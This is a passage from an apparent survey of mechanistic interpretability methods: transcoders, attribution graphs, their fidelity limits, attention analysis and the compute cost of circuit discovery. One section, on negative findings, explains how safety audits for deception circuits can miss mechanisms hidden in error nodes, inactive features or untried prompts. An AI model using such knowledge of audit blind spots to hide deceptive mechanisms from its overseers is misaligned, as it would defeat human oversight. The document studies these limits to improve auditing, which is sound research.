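ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ a₁ + D₂→₃ a₂ + D₃→₃ a₃

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features in layer 1 and D₁→₃ holds the vectors they write to layer 3. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The purpose is to shorten circuits, because several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer.

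The replacement model substitutes these predictions for every MLP output and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, errors compound because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

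To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, which stay fixed from then on.
2. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output.
3. Add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.

The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error node supplies whatever the transcoder misses. If the true output is 5, the error node is 1 when the transcoder predicts 4 and 5 when it predicts 0, and the match is exact in both cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the same point, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the errors are specific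 to the input, so the match holds only for that prompt.

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Each edge's value is the source's strength times a fixed weight, and the values of the edges into a feature add up to its input. For instance, edges of 3 and 1.5 from two features and −0.5 from an error node give an input of 4. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

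Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids the error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without touching an error node. If error nodes supply 20% of the input to every node, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence along a three-step path avoids them. On one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

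### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The resulting graph has parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, and one of them leads to features for sums near 92. Together, the paths favour 95.

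The researchers then set a group of these features in the original model to the negative of its normal value. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The experiment supports the claim that the two paths are separate, but the researchers could not use the graph to make exact predictions.

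*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a sharper test, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". The direct path alone would not have predicted that answer.

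Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and comparing its influence in the graph with its measured effect on later features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Some of this agreement is automatic. If a graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, inhibiting A almost has to lower B, because the fixed vectors determine that effect. Only the effects on C and on the output test the graph. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely.

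A broader test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

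Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they write that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Improvements since 2025

According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the method, including in an open library that supports Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than those on Ameisen and colleagues' sample prompt, but the models and prompts differ.

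Gains are smaller in a comparison on equal terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), all layers share a budget of 360 active features per token instead of each having a fixed share. On the same 100 prompts, sharing the budget raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a term called a bridging loss to transcoder training, which helps the transcoders' outputs work with the rest of the model. When transcoders trained without this term replaced the model's layers, the error in the activations stayed very low, but the output probabilities were further from the original model's than with the term. Accurate activations therefore did not guarantee accurate outputs, and still less that the replacement used the same mechanism as the original.

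### The fidelity problem

Barez and colleagues call the remaining difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. For transcoders, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a transcoder for predicting an MLP layer's output on the training text with few active features.
2. Different calculations can produce the same outputs on that text, or even on every possible input.
3. When several calculations fit, training favours the one with the fewest active features, whether or not the model uses it.
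4. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that the transcoder's features and connections are the model's own.

Two small networks that find the larger of two numbers illustrate the second step (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero):

Network A: b + ReLU(a − b)

Network B: (a + b)/2 + ½ ReLU(a − b) + ½ ReLU(b − a)

Networks A and B both output the larger of two numbers, a and b, but they compute it differently. A adds ReLU(a − b) to b. B adds half the gap, computed as (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a))/2, to the midpoint of a and b. For a = 3 and b = 1, both output 3. But if researchers ablate the unit ReLU(a − b), A outputs 1 and B outputs 2, so someone who studied A as a replacement for B would predict the wrong result for the ablation.

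The third step applies if a is always the larger number in the training data. A stand-in that copies a then fits the data perfectly with no active units, so a sparsity penalty would favour it, even though it would be wrong for a = 1 and b = 3.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a reason to expect limited divergence between a replacement model and the original. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match the model's activations after each. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole replacement model does something entirely different, but a transcoder can still compute a layer's output differently from the original.

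### Transcoders that learn the wrong mechanism

Olah showed that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them as the layer does. His example layer outputs the absolute value of each input number, using two units per number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these units. When Olah set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder learned an additional feature that detects p and outputs p. Using this one feature for p instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original layer has no such feature and processes p with the same units it uses for every other input.

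The difference appears at inputs close to p. Suppose the feature's strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature is active. At p the strength is 1 and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the strength falls to 0.9 and the outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), because each of its outputs depends on only one input.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Olah's reply about sorting algorithms is weaker for them because one early feature can supply the outputs of many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a cross-layer transcoder on a hand-built network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced every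 output without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

The training penalty encourages reusing an early feature over activating new ones later. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of this reuse in the Copenhagen example, where the graph from separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other and the cross-layer graph did not.

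The hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, so memorizing them is easy. A language model has far too many inputs to memorize them all, but the paper also found a case in Gemma 2 2B that suggests memorization. The model completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". Separate transcoders for each layer showed general features for lists of verbs working together with features for "sell", while the cross-layer transcoder showed little more than a lookup from the words of the licence. The verb features also responded to other lists of verbs, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", so the model probably does have them. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so differences in training could partly explain why their results differ.

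When the true features are known, transcoders recover them more accurately than autoencoders do, but still imperfectly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained both on such a testbed. The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, yet the directions it wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's decoder.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers in ordinary language models. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so comparing Jacobians would expose the false feature in Olah's example. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copied single neurons.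 The other features reached only about 0.05 and varied more between training runs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the layer from its most active neurons and a trained linear map. It reproduced the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. So some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoders were much better at isolating specific two-word phrases, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents those phrases separately.

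The score of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own. Olah argues that a perfect match may be undesirable, because features that share neurons add small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out. However, using only the most active neurons, with no training, matched or beat the transcoder's score in late layers. Transcoders should at least match this baseline before researchers treat their features as better descriptions of the computation.

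### What a negative finding is worth

If a replacement model can contain mechanisms that the original lacks, it can also miss some that the original has. Barez and colleagues apply this to safety audits, where finding no deception circuit in a replacement model does not show that the original has none.

Researchers can miss a mechanism in several ways. It may lie in the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. A mechanism may also depend on a feature being inactive, and standard graphs show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and the researchers found this only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. A mechanism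 may also depend on how attention patterns form, which the graphs don't show because they hold those patterns fixed. Finally, it may operate only on prompts that nobody tried.

How much a failed search should reassure auditors depends on how often their method finds a dangerous mechanism when one exists. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that a model has such a mechanism, and their method never raises false alarms. If the method detects these mechanisms 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%. If it detects them 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured this detection rate for attribution graphs, and it differs from the share of prompts for which they give a satisfying explanation, which is a quarter. Lindsey and colleagues nonetheless judge that a failed search with their method would justify only "a very modest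 update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

High agreement between outputs doesn't show that a replacement model computes as the original does. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares models of four sizes and reports that the smallest lacks what it calls extractive circuits. The paper rules out poor transcoders as the cause because the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. This match makes a badly trained transcoder less likely, but networks A and B match 100% of the time and still work differently. It would be more convincing to train a small model to have such a circuit and show that the same method finds it.

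A report of a negative finding should therefore state what fraction of the computation the search covered:

- how many prompts the researchers examined, how they chose them, and how many they could explain
- the replacement score of each graph, before and after pruning
- whether they looked for inactive features that could matter
- how often the method finds similar mechanisms that someone has deliberately trained into a model

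Pruning alone can change a graph's completeness a lot. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their default pruning setting) and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams they published leave out even more.

### Training stand-ins to compute as the original does

Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions, which tests of causal abstraction rely on. These interventions run a network on one input but replace an internal value with the one it has on another input. Researchers would make the same swap in the original and the replacement model and compare the results. For example, the unit ReLU(a − b) in networks A and B has the value 2 for the pair (3, 1). Inserting that value while the networks process (5, 4) makes A output 6 and B output 5.5, although both normally output 5.

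Researchers already use related tests, including the California swap and Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of perturbations. It is harder to decide which part of the original model corresponds to which feature in the replacement model. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that almost any replacement model could pass if researchers were free to choose any mapping. Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing the mapping in advance, using the transcoder's decoder vectors.

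The same comparison could be used in training, by penalizing the replacement model whenever it responds differently to a swap. Barez and colleagues describe this as a promising direction for transcoders. Olah tried a simpler, related penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which takes little compute to estimate from random directions. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the false feature, but some of the other features remained slightly wrong. Olah presents the results as preliminary and warns that a transcoder could learn to game the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active.

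Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialized the transcoder's encoder vectors to the directions that the model's neurons read. After training at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of features still had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. This keeps the features close to the model's own neurons. It would be less suitable if the model's important features were spread across many neurons, the case transcoders were meant to handle.

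Barez and colleagues also propose research into a theoretical limit on how much a stand-in's internal computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error, but they do not derive one. Networks A and B always give the same output, yet ablating the same unit in each makes their outputs differ by half the gap between the inputs, which can be arbitrarily large. A useful limit would therefore have to assume more than a small output error, for example that the stand-in also matches the original's intermediate values or its responses to interventions.

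## What present tools explain about attention and MLP layers

Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what passes from one token to another but not why a head read from the first token.

Attention once seemed the easiest part of a Transformer to explain because its weights are simple to display. An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each token it can read from. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, an early Google Transformer, in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy.

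### The 2019 dispute over attention maps

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention maps do not explain a network's predictions. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, an older design than the Transformer. The attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it. They also often found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

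Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Training adjusts the attention weights together with the rest of the network, so swapping in new weights for one prediction doesn't show that a network could have learned to work that way. They trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights across a whole dataset. A simpler classifier performed worse with these weights than with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

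Barez and colleagues describe the dispute as being about whether attention is sufficient to explain a model's internals. The sceptics were right that it is not, but Wiegreffe and Pinter were also right that attention weights carry information.

### What an attention weight leaves out

A full account of an attention head must cover which tokens it reads from, what it moves from them, and why it reads from those tokens. The attention weights show only the first of these.

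Suppose an attention head can read from two tokens, "Mary" and "yesterday", and gives them scores of 2.2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Putting all the weight on "Mary" would add 0.2 to the logit of some answer, and putting it all on "yesterday" would add 5. With the actual weights, "Mary" adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "yesterday" adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so "yesterday" has almost three times the effect of "Mary" with a ninth of the attention.

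Attention weights don't show where the scores came from either. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2.2 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 0 and −2.2. Something about "Mary" may have raised its score, or something about "yesterday" may have lowered its score.

Standard attribution graphs cover the first two questions, because an edge between two positions combines the attention weight with what the head copies. They don't cover the third because they hold the attention weights fixed, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* still did in 2026. The graphs therefore miss the main step whenever a model has to choose between items in its prompt.

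*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph showed an edge from the "B" token to the answer "B", but not how the model picked B over the other two options. A graph of a wrong answer could have looked much the same.

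### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, filled this gap with query-key attribution. Apart from a constant factor, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that reads, x_k is the stream at the position it may read from, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of feature directions f, with strengths a at the first position and c at the second. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

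score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

The terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

One prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends on a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern the researchers found at the heads reading from "Sue".

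| Feature at the second "Mary" | Paired with "token after Mary" at "Sue" | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The score is 5.0, and nearly all of it comes from two separate matches. If the head detected one combined property, the two rows would be proportional. The real scores had more parts, including a general tendency to attend to names.

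To use these scores in a graph, researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. An edge in a transcoder graph can span many layers. With 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses three layers has 13³ = 2,197 possible routes, because at each layer it can pass through any one head or bypass them all. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But their method loses the fixed connections that transcoders provide across MLP layers, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the prompt being studied.

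For the World War II question, the method showed heads matching "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The method did not show how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

They also tested a simpler prompt, in which the model copies "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key inputs at "Sally" for the 3–10% of heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens. The model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get this effect, which suggests that self-repair affects attention weights as well as outputs.

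The researchers expected the model to answer whether a banana is yellow by recalling the colour and comparing it with the one in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads would miss this mechanism, because much of the difference between the two answers lies in which heads carry the information.

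These interventions are good evidence for the mechanisms on the prompts tested, but the method explains an attention score, not the final attention weight. The weight also depends on the scores of every other token, and researchers still have to search by hand for features that lower those scores. Kamath and colleagues also leave out the effect of token position.

Bushnaq and colleagues include position in a similar calculation, using pairs of weight pieces from their parameter decomposition. In their 67-million-parameter model, one query piece and one key piece together directed several heads towards recent tokens. The query piece was active on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Ablating this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most others had very little effect. No query or key piece was confined to a single head.

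Weight pieces can also add detail to the circuit for indirect object identification, which shows which heads matter but little about what they match. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traced the attention of one of the circuit's induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and read what came next). A query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name contributed most, and editing them removed the attention pattern entirely. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes an approach that takes less compute. It identifies the signals behind a head's attention in one forward pass, without a second network or patching.

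### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Query-key attribution treats each attention head as a unit of analysis. Heads may be poor units if one head does several unrelated jobs or one job is spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained replacements for whole attention layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call the design Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction from earlier tokens and writes one direction to the residual stream, so a single number describes its output at each token:

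z = Σⱼ Aⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the head's attention weight on token j, and w is the direction the head reads. The individual terms show how much each earlier token contributed, which an attention map cannot show. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads, and only the 128 most active contribute at any token. Training minimizes the difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's.

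Lorsa heads include narrower versions of known attention heads, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you". Two of the original heads contributed almost equally to that one. In automated scoring on the smaller Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They did better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3, and no differently in 15.

A Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces, and most of its heads are never active. Its queries and keys are still hard to interpret, because He and colleagues could not reduce their dimension without losing accuracy and had to share them between groups of heads. They also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers through their queries and keys, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.

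In February 2026, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* project page calls complete replacement models. By April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) offered graphs built from such models for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include attention nodes and list the pairs of features that contributed most to each node's attention. One graph now covers all three questions about a head, but the proxy fidelity problem extends to attention, because Lorsa learns its own attention weights, while earlier graphs used the model's real ones.

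The extent of attention superposition remains unclear. He and colleagues report that about 25% of their units are spread across several original heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a different replacement and found that it usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error when each feature was restricted to one head. Yet in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that makes sense only when researchers look at several heads together. The "you" unit doesn't meet this standard, because both original heads behind it are recognizable induction heads. The evidence so far shows that heads share jobs, but not that single heads are impossible to interpret.

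Luger and colleagues also criticize replacements whose units each write a single direction. Lorsa needs separate heads to copy "you", last names and abbreviations, although copying a repeated word is arguably one behaviour. This resembles feature splitting in autoencoders.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model further so that its heads read from fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attention effect behind an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

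### What individual heads do on ordinary text

An attention head that researchers name after one task may do something else on most text. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, lets researchers browse a head's strongest examples across a large dataset and run query-key attribution on any of them. Luger and colleagues used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Head | What they found | What they could not explain |
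|---|---|---|
| Rhyming induction | From "gleam", it reads the line break after "dream" and copies it | Little, on the examples they traced |
| Line width | It joins the two tokens of a year, joins the parts of long words, and measures line length | Why it attends strongly for the years 1000–1986 but not later ones |
| Answer selection | It copies content that the model has marked as relevant, in multiple choice and elsewhere | Whether this is one job or many similar ones |
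| Same-set suppression | From a country, it attends to a city that is not in that country | Many of its examples in ordinary text |

The line width head shows that a description can miss a lot even when each example makes sense. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and query-key attribution correctly shows features for the two parts matching. The examples did not reveal the cutoff at 1986, which the researchers found only by trying every year in a fixed prompt.

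The fourth head was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, though one of them doesn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended most to the wrong city. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a slightly positive cosine similarity, 0.17 on average. Applying the head's query and key matrices changes this to −0.47. For cities elsewhere, the result is close to zero, so the wrong city gets the most attention.

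This head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. An attention map would show only "Ivory" attending to "a", because it displays the words at each position and not the features that earlier layers put there.

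HeadVis mainly requires researchers' time. In all four investigations, researchers had to judge what to try next, and two investigations ended without a description precise enough to test on every example. It may be impossible to describe some heads briefly, because the attention score compares two vectors along many dimensions at once.

### Facts and arithmetic within one token position

Even a complete account of attention would not explain what the model does with the information that attention moves. For example, an attention map might show that the final token of "36+62=" attends to both numbers, but that map is compatible with addition, subtraction or multiplication. The MLP layers at that position do most of the calculation that combines the numbers.

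Factual recall is the less understood of the two standard cases. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and then restored single activations. Restoring those of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token did much to recover the right answer. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a model looks up which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early MLP layers, but could not describe how the neurons turn a name into a sport.

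There may be no short description of how a model looks up facts. If 1,000 athletes each play one of three equally common sports, and their names give no clue to which, any explanation that predicts every answer must contain at least 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits of information. Researchers can still describe the format of the lookup, and Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons involved represent related concepts is a step towards that. Attribution graphs show Texas as an input and Austin as an output, but the transcoder that connects them replaces the neurons that perform this step in the original model.

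*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that when language models do arithmetic, individual MLP neurons each implement a partial rule, such as promoting answers in a certain range. No single neuron performs the addition, but an unordered collection of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

He et al. found similar rules in the heads that carry the numbers to later tokens. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

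Partial rules can together determine a sum, as the paths for last digit and approximate size do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only if the rules are narrow enough. If one rule favours sums that end in 8 and another favours sums from 85 to 110, then 88, 98 and 108 all fit, and the model needs another rule to choose among them.

The explanation is still incomplete. Researchers identify these rules by plotting when a unit is active on a 100 × 100 grid of number pairs, so they learn little about longer sums that need repeated carrying. The plots also don't show exactly how much each rule affects the answer.

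### Counting characters along a curve

The methods described so far treat a feature as a single direction, which fits poorly when a model represents a quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters already in the line, the line width, and whether the next word fits.

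The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Ten autoencoder features covered overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the averages did not lie along one direction.

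The curvature helps attention heads compare two quantities. Suppose counts lie on a unit circle, two degrees per character, so that 45 characters is at 90° and a line width of 50 is at 100°. If a head's query and key matrices rotate the count by 10°, it lines up with the line width and their dot product is 1. At 20 characters, the rotated count is at 50°, and the dot product is cos 50°, or about 0.64. The score peaks when five characters remain. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score could not peak at a chosen difference in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts, which together give a precise estimate of the space left.

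To test this account, the researchers changed the count at the end of a 42-character line by replacing the activation there with the average activation for other counts. Replacing it within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Ablating these dimensions greatly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count by diverting particular attention heads. This check is especially useful because it changes only the prompt, so it doesn't rely on artificial activations.

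Describing the same mechanism with separate features is possible but cumbersome. If the line width also needed ten features, query-key attribution would list 100 feature pairs for one geometric rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax." Their geometric description avoids it, but finding that description took a lot of researcher time and depended on knowing which quantity to look for.

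It is also unclear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked in three open models for curves representing bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found clear curves only for quantities that the current token determines by itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for character count doesn't fit this pattern, because counting characters requires adding up the lengths of many tokens. Either Haiku differs from these smaller models or something else about the task matters. Finding out how common curves are among quantities nobody has thought to measure would take a method that finds curved representations without being told what they represent, as autoencoders do for single directions.

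## What grows with model size

Researchers spent a lot of time finding the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, and the result explained one behaviour. Such work is harder on larger models because researchers have to run more interventions, label more units and use more computing to train dictionaries of features (autoencoders and transcoders), and because few of them have access to the internals of the largest models. These difficulties grow at different rates, and approximations have already removed much of the work of running interventions.

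### Counting edges

Testing every edge by activation patching takes one run per edge per prompt. The number of edges in the usual graph follows from what each component reads. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer:

1. A head in layer l reads the embedding and the outputs of H heads and one MLP layer in each earlier layer, which makes 1 + (H + 1)(l − 1) sources.
2. Adding these up over all layers, with one head per layer, gives S = L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2.
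3. Every head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the heads have 3HS incoming edges.
4. The MLP layers read the same sources plus the heads in their own layer, which adds S + LH.
5. The output reads the embedding and every component, which adds 1 + L(H + 1).

edges = 3HS + (S + LH) + 1 + L(H + 1)

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, S is 870 and the total number of edges is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gets the same total but groups the edges differently, with 28,512 of them joining two heads. For a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, S is 205,480 and the total is about 39.7 million. The largest term is roughly 1.5L²H², so doubling both the number of layers (L) and the number of heads per layer (H) multiplies the number of edges by about 16.

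Each run also takes more computation. A 70-billion-parameter model of this shape has about 1,220 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and about 560 times as many parameters. If the computation per run is proportional to the number of parameters, patching every edge once takes nearly 700,000 times as much computation. The number of edges grows further if the graph allows for an edge to matter at one token position and not at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every position its own nodes, and on indirect object prompts the graph then has about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

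*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports 154,345 patches in 10.3 GPU-hours on a single 48 GB GPU, or about a quarter of a second each. At that speed, the 39.7 million patches for one prompt would take about 2,650 GPU-hours, and each patch would take longer on a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let M(a) be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to a. If δ is small, a straight line approximates M well:

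M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast M changes with each entry of a. If a patch changes a from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and g is (0.5, −0.2), then δ is (2, −1) and the estimated effect is 1.2.

A forward pass on each of the two prompts records the activations, which gives δ for every activation. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, then gives g for every activation. Three passes are therefore enough, regardless of how many components the model has.

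The same three passes also score the edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that a component's input is the sum of the values arriving along its incoming edges, so M has the same gradient with respect to each value. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. A more accurate variant calculates gradients at m points between the two prompts. It takes m forward and backward passes, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that this number still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

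### Where the straight line fails

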